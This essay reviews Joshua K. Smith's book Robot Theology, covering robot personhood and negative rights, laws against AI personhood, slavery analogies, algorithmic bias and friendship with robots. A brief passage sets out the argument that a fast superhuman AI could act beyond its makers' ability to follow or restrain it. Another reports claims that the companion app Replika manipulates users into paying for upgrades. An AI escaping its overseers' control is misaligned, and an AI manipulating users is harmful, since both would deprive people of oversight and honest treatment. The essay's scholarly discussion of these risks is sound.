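# Joshua K. Smith's "Robot Theology: Old Questions through New Media" (2022)

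## The book, its author and its view of technology

*Robot Theology: Old Questions through New Media* is a short book by the American pastor and theologian Joshua K. Smith about how Christians should think about robots and artificial intelligence (AI). Smith takes questions that theologians have argued over for centuries, such as what a human being is, what counts as an idol and whether anyone may own a slave, and asks them about machines. He concludes that some robots should receive moral consideration and limited legal protection, although they are not human and need not be conscious.

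Three theological terms recur in his work. Christian anthropology is the theological study of what a human being is, not the study of human cultures. Imago Dei (Latin for "image of God") is the doctrine, from the first chapter of Genesis, that God made human beings in his own image. Eschatology is teaching about the final destiny of people and the world.

### Smith's career and the book's readers

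Smith worked with machines before he came to theology. In high school he expected to program industrial robots, but there were few courses and his economic and social background closed them to him, as he recalled in a July 2023 interview, U.S. Catholic's *AI isn't all doom and gloom, says this theologian*. He joined the military mainly to get to college, and there he worked on Phalanx, a gun system that defends ships at close range. According to the U.S. Navy, Phalanx can autonomously search for an incoming missile or aircraft, track it, fire on it and assess whether it has destroyed the target. Smith remembers that people form bonds "in a way" with such a system because it becomes part of the team. They could do so without believing that the gun had feelings, which is close to the view he later took of robots in general.

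He then studied religion at William Carey University and earned a master's degree at Gateway Seminary and a doctorate in theology at Midwestern Baptist Theological Seminary. An October 2022 biography in Metacast's *Understanding Robotic Futurism* describes him as senior pastor of a Southern Baptist church in Mississippi. Preston Sprinkle, in *Robot Theology, AI, and Sex Robots*, also introduces him as co-chair of the Technology Hub at the Kirby Laing Centre, which works on public theology.

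Smith's dissertation was a critique of "robotic futurism" and its potential for dehumanization. Robotic futurism consists of predictions about intelligent machines by writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec. In its popular forms, according to Amy DeBaets's *The Robot as Person* (2012), intellect counts for nearly everything and a mind without a body is the highest form of existence. DeBaets also notes that some of the forecasts fared badly. Moravec predicted in 2000 that robots would be vacuuming and dusting houses by 2010; robot vacuums arrived, but dusting requires handling objects in three dimensions, a difficulty he had not explored. Smith's *Robotic Persons* (2021) brought the subject to evangelical readers, with warnings about robots in work, war and sex.

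Wipf and Stock's *Robot Theology* (2022) followed on 13 January 2022, a paperback of 154 pages under the firm's Resource Publications imprint. Between a short introduction and a short conclusion stand seven chapters, whose titles appear in Perlego's *Robot Theology*, the e-book edition, and whose contents the theologian John Reader (2022) went through in a review for the William Temple Foundation:

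1. "Gods and Robots Have Always Been Around": people have long tried to pass beyond human limits by technical means, and they are tempted to revere what they build.
2. "Welcome to the World of Robot Ethics": objective moral standards come from God, and Christians can judge technologies by them.
3. "Christian Anthropology, Patiency, and Personhood": Smith sorts out several senses of "person" and argues for protecting certain robots.
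4. "Getting Robot Rights Wrong": the debate over rights for robots, which in Reader's view is struggling to catch up with events.
5. "Friendship with Robots": what the Bible, philosophers and psychologists mean by friendship, and how far a machine can share in it.
6. "Robots, Racism, and Theology": a biblical account of race, and the bias that designers build into their products.
7. "Robots and Pastoral Ministry": whether someone can be present to others without a body in the room.

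Smith wrote primarily for pastors and lay Christians. The book might improve conversations like one that Joel Wentz, a pastor in Maine, recalls in his review, *A Handbook for Christian Engagement with AI*. At a two-day meeting of ministry leaders, robots and AI got about ten minutes, in which some people declared that a robot could never be a person and others declared that God was still in control. Smith also wrote for ethicists who leave religion out of their work. The philosopher David Gunkel, a leading writer on robot rights, recommends the book in his endorsement to Christians of every denomination and to the "seemingly secular" fields of AI and robot ethics, saying that religious traditions framed many of the ideas those fields rely on.

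### Robots as a new medium

According to Reader, Smith's main aim is to examine how robots can serve as "new media" for theology and metaphysics in an age of scientism, the belief that science alone gives knowledge (page 4). A medium here is something like a stage on which people act out a question they already had. Smith applies the phrase to race in *Are Robots Racist?*, an article drawn from the same research. He thinks the way people talk about a servant they can build to order reveals old habits of thought, though he does not equate a robot's servitude with chattel slavery.

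The history of AI shows how a machine can expose a weakness in an old doctrine, and it is a better example than most in the theological literature. DeBaets recalls that early researchers took "intelligence" to mean the things they themselves found hard, such as chess. They did not count walking, talking or getting on with other people, which most two-year-olds manage but which proved much harder to build. She sees a parallel with Christian anthropologies that located the Imago Dei (the image of God) in human reason. Anyone who held that view could look at a chess computer and see what the view left out, without needing a new doctrine. Marius Dorobantu makes a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions*, so the idea is not Smith's alone.

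Smith gives two reasons why theologians had left the subject to others (page 3). The first is a pessimistic view of human nature. Reader does not explain the connection, but presumably a theologian who expects sinful people to build sinful things sees little to learn from the results. In the interview, Smith complained of a "digital monasticism" among Christians who try to hide from technology. The second reason is human exceptionalism, the belief that humans differ in kind from everything else in creation, which Christians usually base on the Imago Dei. Smith himself thinks humans are unique in their function, not in their being. DeBaets takes three common readings of the Imago Dei from the theologian Noreen Herzfeld ("reason, regency, or relationship"). Smith's view seems closest to regency, in which God has given humans a job to do on his behalf.

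Smith somewhat overstates theologians' neglect of robots. DeBaets called the theological literature on robots thin ten years before Smith did, yet she could list nine authors, some with whole books on the subject. One was Herzfeld, whom DeBaets faults for relying too heavily on human uniqueness. Belief in human uniqueness evidently did not keep Herzfeld from writing about AI, though it may well have shaped her conclusions. Another was Russell Bjork, a computer scientist with a theology degree, who found no necessary conflict between human-level AI and biblical teaching about the soul. Smith's charge is much more accurate for evangelicals and their pastors, the people he knew best. According to Kirkus Reviews (2021), his earlier book made the same charge against evangelical thinkers in particular and also blamed the long "cold war" between Christianity and science.

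### Idolatry and the Tower of Babel

Wipf and Stock's description of the book includes the sentence "Technology is a prayer; it reveals the depth of our eschatology." In other words, people look to their machines for what they ultimately hope for, so the machines are evidence of those hopes. For example, the futurists Kurzweil and Moravec look forward to copying a mind into a computer so that it need not die, which is an alternative to the answer Christians already have to death. Smith told U.S. Catholic that the story of technology is theological because it concerns how people estranged from the world and their Creator deal with "death, disease, and brokenness".

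Chapter 1 warns of idolatry, which Smith finds in the urge to manipulate and control robots in a search for identity and security, and in the temptation to revere new technologies (page 15). Some people in the field do talk this way. A sermon illustration in Christianity Today quotes the writer Sam Harris saying that "we're in the process of building some sort of God", and suggests that preachers use the remark to warn against home-made gods. But hardly anyone literally worships technology, and Smith's point is more persuasive when applied to trust. *About Faith, Technology, and the Ethics of AI* (Smith, 2024) compares present-day "trusting in the code" with the trust that earlier societies placed in divine providence. A bank clerk who turns down a loan because the system has scored the applicant too low, and who cannot say why, has trusted the software in place of her own judgment, even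 though she has no religious feelings about it.

Chapter 2 turns to the Tower of Babel. In Genesis 11, people who share one language set out to build a city and a tower reaching to heaven, and God confuses their speech and scatters them. Smith reads the story as condemning the builders' wish to subvert their Creator through technology, not ambitious engineering or human cooperation in general. This reading leaves Christians free to build large things together, and makes the moral question what they build them for. But purposes are hard to establish. The people of Babel had one stated aim, whereas a modern AI system has thousands of makers with different motives, including curing diseases and earning a bonus.

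Reader also credits Smith with the view that technology is a "profoundly religious ideology" rather than just a tool. Theologians commonly accept part of this view. Herzfeld, in *Theology and Technology*, defines technology to include the skills, attitudes and social structures that go with a machine, as well as the machine itself. Smith goes further by calling the whole religious, and Reader worries that he is treating all technology as theological. Smith's own statements are also somewhat in tension. He holds that technology is not innately good or bad, writes in the article on race that it is never value-neutral, and compares it in the interview to fire, which can cook dinner or burn down the house. The first two claims are consistent if each device carries its makers' values and those values vary, but the comparison to fire doesn't fit this explanation because nobody designed fire.

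### Four tests for a technology

If technology is neither good nor bad in itself, Christians have to judge each technology separately, and Smith gives them four tests (page 27). A technology must not conflict with God's moral law. It must promote the Christian understanding of love. It must foster stewardship, the biblical duty to look after a world that belongs to God. And it must not oppress people or limit their liberty and conscience.

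Suppose that a woman of 84 lives alone with a home care robot (the example is not Smith's). The robot reminds her to take her tablets, steadies her on the stairs, chats with her in the evening and sends video to her son.

*God's moral law.* The Ten Commandments require children to honor their parents, and the robot may help the son do so. They also forbid false witness. If the robot tells her that it missed her while she was out, strict readers of the commandment will consider that a lie, though lenient ones will accept it as politeness.

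The robot promotes love if it does the lifting and the son spends his visits talking to his mother, but not if he stops visiting. Smith told *U.S. Catholic* that robots could be great supplements to caregivers but would not replace them, so he would presumably approve of the first case and not the second.

Stewardship would require weighing the metals, electricity and family money the robot uses against the chance that it saves her from a fall and a hospital stay.

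*Liberty and conscience.* She should know who sees the video and be able to switch it off. Her conversations need as much care as the video. Writing about AI in mental health care, the computer scientist Jennifer George (2022) observes that people are more comfortable disclosing intimate details to a bot than to a human being, so the manufacturer could learn things that the son does not know.

The exercise is useful for finding problems that a buyer comparing prices might miss, such as the deception, the empty visiting chair and the camera. But it doesn't produce a verdict, partly because Smith's tests, as Reader lists them, have no order of priority. Applied strictly, they would exclude even a parking meter, which neither promotes love nor fosters stewardship, while a loose reading would allow almost anything. The tests also don't help much where Christians already disagree. A pacifist and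 a believer in just war both accept God's moral law but would still reach opposite conclusions about Phalanx.

Smith believes that moral standards are objective and God-given, in which case his tests apply to people outside the church too. An atheist engineer has no reason to accept them on that authority, and would probably already hold only the test of liberty and conscience. Smith does want non-Christians to agree. He calls for common ground with them in the article on race, and Reader reports him as saying that machines should aid "an array of religions and ideologies", which is hard to reconcile with a requirement to promote the Christian understanding of love. DeBaets suggests a solution, which is that people can use a theological insight without accepting the theology behind it. Love would then become concern for the user's welfare, and stewardship would become sustainability. Most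 engineers could accept these principles, though they could find the same ones in many secular codes of ethics.

### Between doom and utopia

In the 2023 interview, Smith placed himself between the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who have warned that AI could end humanity, and Kurzweil, who expects it to end poverty and bring equality. Smith regards neither future as fixed. He sees technical invention as a "common grace", a gift that God gives to believers and unbelievers alike, but he also expects companies to cut jobs and doubts that everyone will share in the profits. In a second podcast that year, *Will AI Kill Us All or Help Us Write Better Sermons?*, Sprinkle found him "somewhat hopeful" but worried about abuse without careful regulation.

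Smith argues more convincingly against utopian views of technology than against apocalyptic ones, because he gives reasons for rejecting utopia. He argues that a robotic arm costing $100,000, with one or two people to maintain it, is cheaper than a staff, and that the savings go to the arm's owner. His response to apocalyptic views is mostly to explain their appeal. He says Christians are drawn to them because images such as the Terminator are hard to forget, and he considers such images unrealistic because people and machines have long worked in teams.

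That may explain why many people are afraid, but it does not answer the argument for catastrophic risk, which does not depend on a hostile machine like the Terminator. In Harris's version, a machine that thinks a million times faster than its makers would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week, and its makers could hardly follow what it was doing, let alone restrain it. To rebut this, Smith would have to show that no such machine is coming, or that people could control one. Long experience with human-machine teams does not settle the matter, because a system like Phalanx does one narrow job. Elsewhere in the interview, Smith grants the pessimists a premise when he says that an AI making a decision "doesn't care" whether it harms you or someone you love. Their argument requires only that the machine be indifferent and highly capable.

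## Personhood, moral standing and legal rights for robots

The central proposal of *Robot Theology*, made in chapter 3, is that there may be ethical reasons to give certain robots negative rights, because people and the environment might benefit (page 45 in Reader's account). A negative right is a right not to be treated in a certain way, such as being beaten, rather than a right to be given something, such as schooling. How radical the proposal is depends on what kind of person Smith takes a robot to be.

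### Four kinds of person

Smith lists four kinds of personhood: moral, psychological, legal and relational (page 48). The political scientist Gellers (2021) uses the same four in *Rights for Robots*. He traces the first three back at least to the 1700s and finds the relational kind in Indigenous and traditional societies. A sidewalk delivery robot is a good test case for these categories.

| Kind of person | What it takes, for Smith | The delivery robot |
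|---|---|---|
| Moral | Acting morally, and therefore also being owed moral treatment | No. It picks a route but cannot answer for the choice. |
| Psychological | Sentience, the ability to suffer, and intentionality (thoughts or aims directed at something) | Almost certainly not. It heads for an address, but nothing suggests that it can suffer. |
| Legal | Being a subject of law or exercising rights | Arguably, in some American states |
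| Relational | A relationship with a moral agent, or a part in that agent's story | Yes for some people, no for others |

Smith told U.S. Catholic that Starship's delivery robots had received "certain pedestrian rights". Virginia passed the first American law of this type in 2017, according to FindLaw's *Should Sidewalk Robots Have Legal Rights as Pedestrians*. Under the Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices*, a robot on the sidewalk has "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Gellers cites the view that a legal person needs only the capacity to hold one legal right, and by that standard the robot qualifies. But the same section requires the robot to display its operator's identity, requires the operator to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance, and makes anyone who uses the robot for a crime criminally liable. The D.C. Code's *Operation of a personal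 delivery device* is worded more carefully. It gives the robot a pedestrian's "obligations and rights-of-way", which are rules about who goes first. Gunkel cites the Virginia law in favor of robot rights, but he concedes, in a passage quoted in the critical blog post *The Virginia Incident*, that the legislature was not addressing robot personhood.

Rivers are a better precedent for Smith. Gellers lists the Whanganui in New Zealand and the Atrato in Colombia among the rivers with legally recognized rights, and Smith compares robot rights to protecting a river from pollution. Ships are better still, because people build them. American courts have long treated a ship itself as the offender, so that an injured party could seize it when the owner was abroad. Gellers stresses that judges did so for practical reasons, not because they thought ships had minds. Smith is therefore right that legal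 personhood does not require consciousness, but this does not settle whether it would be useful for robots.

Relational personhood is harder to turn into law. "I think a person is a character within a story," Smith said in the interview. A student who gets supper from the same delivery robot every evening may well have given it a name, while a man whose wheelchair it is blocking sees it as an obstacle. Neither is mistaken, but a legislature has to give the robot one status for everybody. Smith treats robot rights as a matter of legal personhood, and his reason for granting them seems to be the relationships people have with robots.

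### Agents and patients

A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it, while a moral patient is a being that can be treated rightly or wrongly. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent. Smith wants something like patient status for social robots, which are built to interact with people by speech, gesture or other social signals. In his view, they deserve moral consideration even if they never become moral agents or pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation.

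Smith thinks that attributing agency to robots risks dehumanizing people, which could happen in at least two ways. If people say that a self-driving car "decided" to run a red light, its engineers can deny that the decision was theirs. And if a machine that only computes counts as a moral agent, people start to see moral choice as computation and themselves as slower computers.

Smith also thinks it is dangerous to deny social robots any standing, because Christians who ignore the subject risk ending up with an unbiblical picture of the human person (page 57). That is a good reason for theologians to study robots, but not for robots to have standing. The reason for standing has to come from Smith's argument about injury to humans.

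Smith had changed his mind by the time he refused to call robots agents. In *Robotic Persons* (2021) he proposed that sex robots should be able, and legally entitled, to refuse an encounter. In the blog post *Robotic Persons V*, writerofminds (2022), a Christian blogger who works on AI, quotes his statement in that book that "full humanoid consciousness is irrelevant for being considered a moral agent" (page 188), and asks why he then thought robots could not be moral agents on the battlefield. The 2022 position avoids this inconsistency, but it reduces a robot's refusal to a design feature, like a seat-belt alarm.

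### The argument from injury to humans

The following is a reconstruction of Smith's main argument from Reader's summary and Smith's other work, not his own wording:

1. People respond socially to robots that behave in humanlike ways, whatever is or is not inside the machine.
2. Someone who mistreats such a robot can suffer moral injury, which is damage to conscience or character, and may go on to treat people worse.
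3. Society ought to protect human dignity from that damage.
4. Limited negative rights for qualified robots would help to protect it.
5. Society therefore has a reason to grant those rights.

Immanuel Kant argued in much the same way that a man who is cruel to his dog becomes hard toward people.

Plenty of evidence shows that people respond socially to machines. Gellers notes that Gunkel cites numerous experiments in which people give computers social standing, and that mourners in Japan have held funerals for hundreds of defunct Aibo robot dogs. People can respond this way without any false belief, since owners who hold a funeral for a robot dog presumably know it was a machine.

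The claim about injury is much weaker. Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues (2013), in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, showed volunteers a video of someone tormenting a toy dinosaur robot. The volunteers felt sorry for the robot and were more physically aroused than when they watched friendly treatment. But a healthy conscience would produce that distress, and the study did not follow anyone who had done the tormenting. Alexis Hiniker and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, tested more directly whether habits carry over from machines to people, using manners as the example. An on-screen character taught children to say "bungo" when they wanted it to speak faster. Many of the children then tried the word on their parents, but few tried it on a researcher they had just met. So habits can carry over,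 but even children are selective about it, and saying a nonsense word is very different from being cruel. A good study would have to follow people who abuse robots over time, and separate the effect of the abuse from the likelihood that these people were already cruel.

One of Smith's arguments does not depend on statistics. In the 2021 book, writerofminds reports, he treats acting out abuse on a humanlike robot as self-harm, because it corrupts the abuser's character even if nobody else suffers. Many Christians would agree, since Jesus condemned lust in the heart as well as adultery. But this argument makes a law against such abuse harder to justify. Laws mostly protect people from one another, and a man who beats his own robot in private has injured only himself. A law to stop him would restrict his liberty for the good of his soul, which is hard to reconcile with Smith's insistence that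 technology must not limit liberty and conscience.

Even if the injury is real and serious enough to justify a law, robots might not need rights. Most countries punish cruelty to dogs without making dogs legal persons, and a legislature could ban the abuse of humanlike robots in the same way. Unlike the law against vandalism, such a ban would apply to people who abuse their own robots. Smith told U.S. Catholic that he likes the approach of Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who thinks about robots the way people think about animals. Her comparison points toward a cruelty law rather than personhood.

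Legal personhood would let someone go to court in the robot's name. This makes sense for a river, which can be clean or polluted regardless of the effect on anyone's character. But on Smith's argument, the robot has nothing at stake, so its guardian would be suing to protect the attacker's character. The same difficulty arises under theories of rights. On the will theory, a right gives its holder a choice that others must respect, and on the interest theory, it protects the holder's welfare. A delivery robot has no will of the relevant kind and, as far as anyone can tell, no welfare.

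Smith's best reply is that people learn from a thing's legal status how to regard it. In the 2021 book, as writerofminds reads it, he worries that people will see robots as "just machines" and then think no better of the humans whose work the robots take over. On this view, legal personhood for robots would limit how far a human's value could fall. This argument differs from the one about cruelty, and it isn't strong. Legal status for a self-checkout machine would not give the cashier it replaced the money and respect she needs.

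It is also unclear which robots would qualify. In 2021 Smith held that a robotic person must have a body. writerofminds (2022) replied in *Robotic Persons III* that Christians already believe in persons without bodies, beginning with God. Requiring a body would also exclude most AI, which the computational biologist Swamidass describes as "usually disembodied" in *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence*. If mistreating robots endangers the user's character, then screaming abuse at a chatbot that answers like a frightened woman should too.

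### Exceptionalism, liability and the robot's own interests

Reader asks whether Smith's position is just "a watered-down version of human exceptionalism", since robots matter in it only because of what happens to humans. That description is accurate, but it does not refute the position, and Smith, who believes that humans have a unique calling from God, has no obvious reason to be embarrassed by it. Reader prefers to think of "assemblages" of humans and non-humans that develop together. This may describe life with robots better, but it leaves unclear who has been wronged when somebody smashes one. Reader is more convincing when he doubts, in discussing chapter 4, that a Christian perspective adds anything distinctive to the robot rights debate, since a secular follower of Kant could accept the whole argument from injury.

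The most practical objection is that talk of robot rights could shield the companies behind harmful AI from legal accountability. Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale make this argument in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), where they call such talk a smoke screen. There is some historical support for this concern. Gellers observes that the legal personhood of corporations limits the responsibility of the people in them, and that ships too have sometimes shielded individuals. But the power to seize a ship also helped victims who could not reach its owner.

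This objection applies to Smith's 2021 proposal, because he wanted robots to have legal responsibility and accountability as well as rights. It applies less to the 2022 version, because a robot with only negative rights has no legal duties, so its operator still has to pay for the damage, as in Virginia. But even a negative right could obstruct an accident investigation. If a robot had a right not to be dismantled, its manufacturer could cite that right to keep investigators from opening it. A careful law would have to make exceptions for inspection, repair and recall, which might leave very little of the right.

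The opposite complaint is that Smith does too little for robots. He admits that consciousness is hard to establish even in humans, yet, as writerofminds complains, he never allows that a robot could be a real victim of abuse. That possibility should be taken seriously. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an essay by Tony Rost in The Regulatory Review, cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 25 to 30 percent for the chance that AI will have some kind of inner experience within ten years. Rost adds that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory.

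Smith could answer that his argument works whether or not robots feel anything, so nobody has to settle whether they are conscious before protecting them. That is an advantage, but the argument would protect the wrong machines. It would cover a doll that sobs when struck but not a suffering program with no face or voice, because only the doll is likely to affect anyone's character. Smith also needs to base moral standing on the machine's own capacity to suffer, if it has one. He leaves room for this in one sentence of the 2021 book, where he suggests expanding personhood "to not only what God created but also what humans create" (page 83).

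### The image of God as an argument about robots

In *Robotic Persons*, Smith argued that legal personhood for robots had a broader purpose than preventing cruelty. He called it "the best way to advocate for human rights" and a "bulwark against dehumanization". Kirkus Reviews found the argument paradoxical and objected to the book's conservative sexual ethics, but called the book "often thoughtful". Smith would give robots only legal rights. He held that natural rights belonged to humans alone because God made them in his image, whereas people would make robots "in the image of humans, not in the image of God" (page 107).

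The blogger writerofminds objects that a robot made in the image of humans would be made in God's image too, just as a photograph of a photograph of John Doe is still a picture of John Doe. This objection works if the image is a resemblance, such as the ability to reason. But Smith locates the image in the purpose God gave to humans, partly because a test of abilities would exclude people with severe disabilities. On that view, the image is more like an ambassador's post, which nobody acquires by resembling the ambassador. The blogger replies that humans could delegate the post to robots. Whether they may do so depends on God's permission, which the Bible doesn't address, so it is hard for Smith to insist that robots could never bear the image.

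Smith's view of the image of God also undercuts his fear of humanlike robots. He wrote that "the more robots become like humans, the less humans image God properly" (page 157). But if the image is an assignment from God, a machine cannot take it away by doing the work well, just as a disabled person does not lose it by being unable to do the work.

Smith's 2022 view that humans are unique in function and not in being is hard to reconcile with his claim in the 2021 book that robots can never be human persons because they lack a soul (page 101), since having a soul sounds like a difference in being. Perhaps Smith changed his mind, or perhaps he meant only that humans are creatures like any other, to whom God has given a special office. On the second reading, he can still say that only humans have natural rights, because the rights come with the office, but then the soul is irrelevant to the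 argument.

The 2023 interview fits this reading fairly well. Smith expected robots to become legal persons but said that AI "will never be human", and he based moral rights on "our status as human". Rivers are not human either, so the fact that a robot is not human does not settle what it might be owed.

### Two church statements

In April 2019 the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission of Smith's own denomination, the Southern Baptist Convention, issued a statement of principles on AI. Nearly 70 evangelical leaders signed it. According to the Biblical Recorder, the statement affirms that God made every human being "with intrinsic and equal worth, dignity, and moral agency, distinct from all creation". It denies that any technology should have a level of human identity, worth, dignity or moral agency. Baptist Standard's *Evangelicals raise spiritual questions about artificial intelligence*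 also quotes a passage that welcomes AI as a "tool" to inform moral decisions.

Smith's 2021 remarks on moral agency conflict with this statement, but his 2022 position is largely consistent with it. He agrees that robots are not human and should not count as moral agents, and a rule against beating them would not give them human dignity. The commission is also less worried than Smith about competition from machines. The signatories say on the ERLC's website that nothing people create can "supplant humanity as His image-bearers".

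The Vatican's note *Antiqua et nova* (2025) shares Smith's concern about habits. It warns that children who treat chatbots like people may learn to treat human relationships as transactions. It also says that only humans are truly moral agents and that nobody should misrepresent AI as a person. Smith accepts that people will bond with humanlike machines and wants rules for how people treat those machines, whereas the Vatican would discourage people from confusing machines with persons in the first place. The Vatican's approach seems better for toys and chatbots, which designers can make less humanlike. It does less for the owner of a robot dog, who grieves for it despite knowing it is a machine.

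### The law in 2026

American legislators have been moving away from Smith's proposal. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024, and by late June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review, similar bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March. Its sponsor told the Oklahoma Voice that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" (quoted in Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). The bill seems to have gone no further that session. Its last listed action is from 21 April (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *HB 3546*, 2026), and most of the state's AI bills were reported to have stalled (Eger, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump’s order*, 2026). In September a Kentucky legislator proposed a law to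 prevent AI from being considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

Liability and theology both recur in these debates. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, the sponsor of Ohio's bill answered "imago dei". Smith distrusts this kind of argument. He wrote in his article on race that the claim that "Humans alone are made in the image of God", when used against legal rights for robots, reminded him of old arguments for racial hierarchy. He accepts the doctrine but does not think it settles what the law should be. The law has treated ships and some rivers as legal persons, which supports his view.

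Rost mainly objects that none of these measures has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review, so they would bind future systems as well as present ones. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates on behalf of animals, has challenged Utah's law on separation-of-powers grounds, and the case was pending in June. The dispute also involves rivers. Washington's bill would deny legal status to AI, weather and astronomical objects, and its sponsor introduced it three months after voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights.

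Much of what Smith wants is compatible with a ban on AI personhood. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood, but his argument from injury requires neither sentience nor personhood. A state with such a law could still outlaw torturing a humanlike robot in public, just as it can let delivery robots use crosswalks.

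## Slavery, friendship and bodily presence

Smith recognized old racial arguments in the case against robot rights because he had grown up with them. In his article on race, he recalls people citing a verse in Leviticus against crossbreeding livestock to tell him that Black and white people were biologically different and that he shouldn't date girls of color. Chapter 6 of *Robot Theology* discusses the resemblance between these arguments and those against robot rights. It also covers racial bias in the machines people already use, a separate and better documented problem.

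### Robots as slaves

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek about artificial workers who rise against their makers. Smith told U.S. Catholic that the word means "forced labor" or "servant". He thinks the purpose of robots has not changed, since nobody wants technology that won't serve them.

A word's origin proves little about what it now names, and Smith relies more on two literary scholars. Gregory Hampton's *Imagining Slaves and Robots in Literature, Film, and Popular Culture* traces the racial portrayal of robots to Čapek's play and connects stories of machine rebellion with the lives of enslaved people. Louis Chude-Sokei's *The Sound of Culture* covers the reverse comparison, in books and music that represent Black people as machines.

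Smith thinks the excuses for slavery and for robot servitude are alike, as well as the images. In his view, slaveholders mainly wanted cheap labor and used racism to justify taking it. Companies that buy robots want workers who take no breaks or sick days, and people who see nothing wrong with this say, "They are not like us." Some scholars even hold that robots "should be slaves". Smith doesn't name them, but the computer scientist Joanna Bryson published an essay called *Robots Should Be Slaves* in 2010. She argued that people fully own their robots and that humanizing robots dehumanizes real people. Smith shares her fear of dehumanization but draws the opposite conclusion. He denies that anyone has a moral right to make chattel slaves "of anything or anyone", though he adds that a robot's servitude is not identical to chattel slavery.

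Smith concedes more with that caveat than he seems to notice. Slavery was wrong because the enslaved were people, with plans and families of their own, and their owners had every opportunity to see it. "They are not like us" was a lie about them, but it is true of a robot vacuum. Two arguments can have the same wording when only one has true premises, so the resemblance can't show that anyone is wronging robots.

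Smith agrees that AI will never be human, but he told the futurist Tracey Follows, in *The Future of You*, that being distinct from something "doesn't mean I have a right to treat it however I ...". This principle is sound, and it is why people may not torment dogs, but it leaves open which differences matter. Skin color has no bearing on whether someone can be wronged, whereas having no experiences at all plausibly does, and most people mean that a robot has no experiences when they call it just a machine.

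The history of slavery does give a reason for caution. People who profit from a worker's low status are poor judges of it, and slaveholders were very sure of their judgment. If a future machine showed serious signs of suffering, nobody should take its manufacturer's word that it was only software, and an independent investigation would be justified. But this doesn't give standing to the robots of 2022.

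The analogy is more useful as an argument about the people who make and buy robots. Smith says that the desire for entities made only to serve "says more about us than it does about them". Wanting clean dishes reveals little about us, but a company that gives its kitchen robot a human face, a soft voice and a habit of apologizing is selling the experience of being obeyed. A customer who enjoys that experience may be practicing something ugly. The obvious remedy is to build a robot that looks like a machine, because legal protection for the robot would not stop companies from selling that experience.

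Comparing Black people to machines is an old racist habit, as Chude-Sokei's history shows, and some readers will take Smith's comparison as an insult, though he intends it as a warning. Smith also describes automated trucks as the "forced labor of robots", but a truck has no will, so it can't be forced. The drivers are the ones who stand to lose, and by his count they hold more than a million American jobs.

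### Racial bias in present systems

Smith's claims about bias don't depend on a theory of robot personhood, because the victims are human. He points out that soap dispensers and facial recognition work poorly for Black users, and that automated programs reject job applicants because of their names. He also cites Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* on search engines that presented Black girls as sexual objects, and Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* on PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will happen and recommends where officers should patrol.

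Smith's claim that "algorithms embody the prejudice of their designers" is too narrow. If police have patrolled one district heavily for years, they have recorded more crime there, and a program that learns from those records will send them back even if its programmers have no prejudice. Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, gave a similar example when she appeared with Smith on Follows's podcast. During the pandemic, algorithms predicted British students' grades, and some very capable students did badly because their schools had no history of sending people to leading universities.

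The right remedy for bias depends on its cause. Smith wants more Black people in the technology industry, where he puts their share at 10.5 percent in 2018, and earlier science and technology teaching in poor school districts. A more diverse team would probably notice a soap dispenser that failed to detect some members' hands. But diversity alone could not correct decades of police records, and someone would have to check the program's results for each group. Smith's call for Christians to demand transparency about police technology would help more with police bias. He also admires the scholar Philip Butler, who created a distinctly Black chatbot instead of trying to remove all culture from the technology.

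### Friendship with robots

In John's Gospel, Jesus tells his disciples that he calls them friends and no longer servants, because a servant does not know his master's business. On that view, a robot built to serve starts as a servant rather than a friend. Aristotle's account is more open to friendship with a robot. He distinguished friendships based on usefulness or pleasure from those in which each person cares about the other's good for the other's sake. A robot can certainly be useful and pleasant, so the dispute is over whether it can care, and how much it matters if it can't.

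According to Reader, chapter 5 begins with the biblical idea of friendship and adds modern philosophical and psychological views. Smith concludes that robots can supplement human friendships but not replace them, because replacement would devalue the human ones. He told Follows that machines could become our friends, "perhaps even better friends", but that people should not outsource their duties to one another. He describes himself as a hardcore introvert who would be perfectly happy with books and R2-D2, but he considers this a fault because he believes people were made for relationships. In his 2021 book, he also worries that care robots would let children neglect their elderly parents. writerofminds replies that families already pay other humans to do this work.

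Smith models these relationships on Kate Darling's comparison with animals, in which robots are neither human nor alien but still have a role in the community. He expects an affordable home robot to become part of the family "just like a dog". The comparison shows how a bond can matter a great deal without being a human friendship, but it suits a robot dog better than a chatbot. A real dog has feelings of its own, and no company can change its personality overnight. A dog also can't talk, so its owner still needs other people for conversation, whereas a chatbot competes with them to meet that need.

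Smith also worries about exploitation and surveillance by whoever controls the robot. He accuses Replika, an AI companion app, of manipulating its users into paying for upgrades. "It's the creators that I'm afraid of," he told Follows. In the same conversation, Singler warned of "corporate hacking" of the human tendency to treat things as people. This is Smith's best argument about friendship, because it holds whatever the machine is like inside. A friend whose employer earns money from every hour you spend with her has a conflict of interest, even if she is kind. The objection would be much weaker against a robot that ran entirely on its owner's computer, required no subscription and sent no data to its maker.

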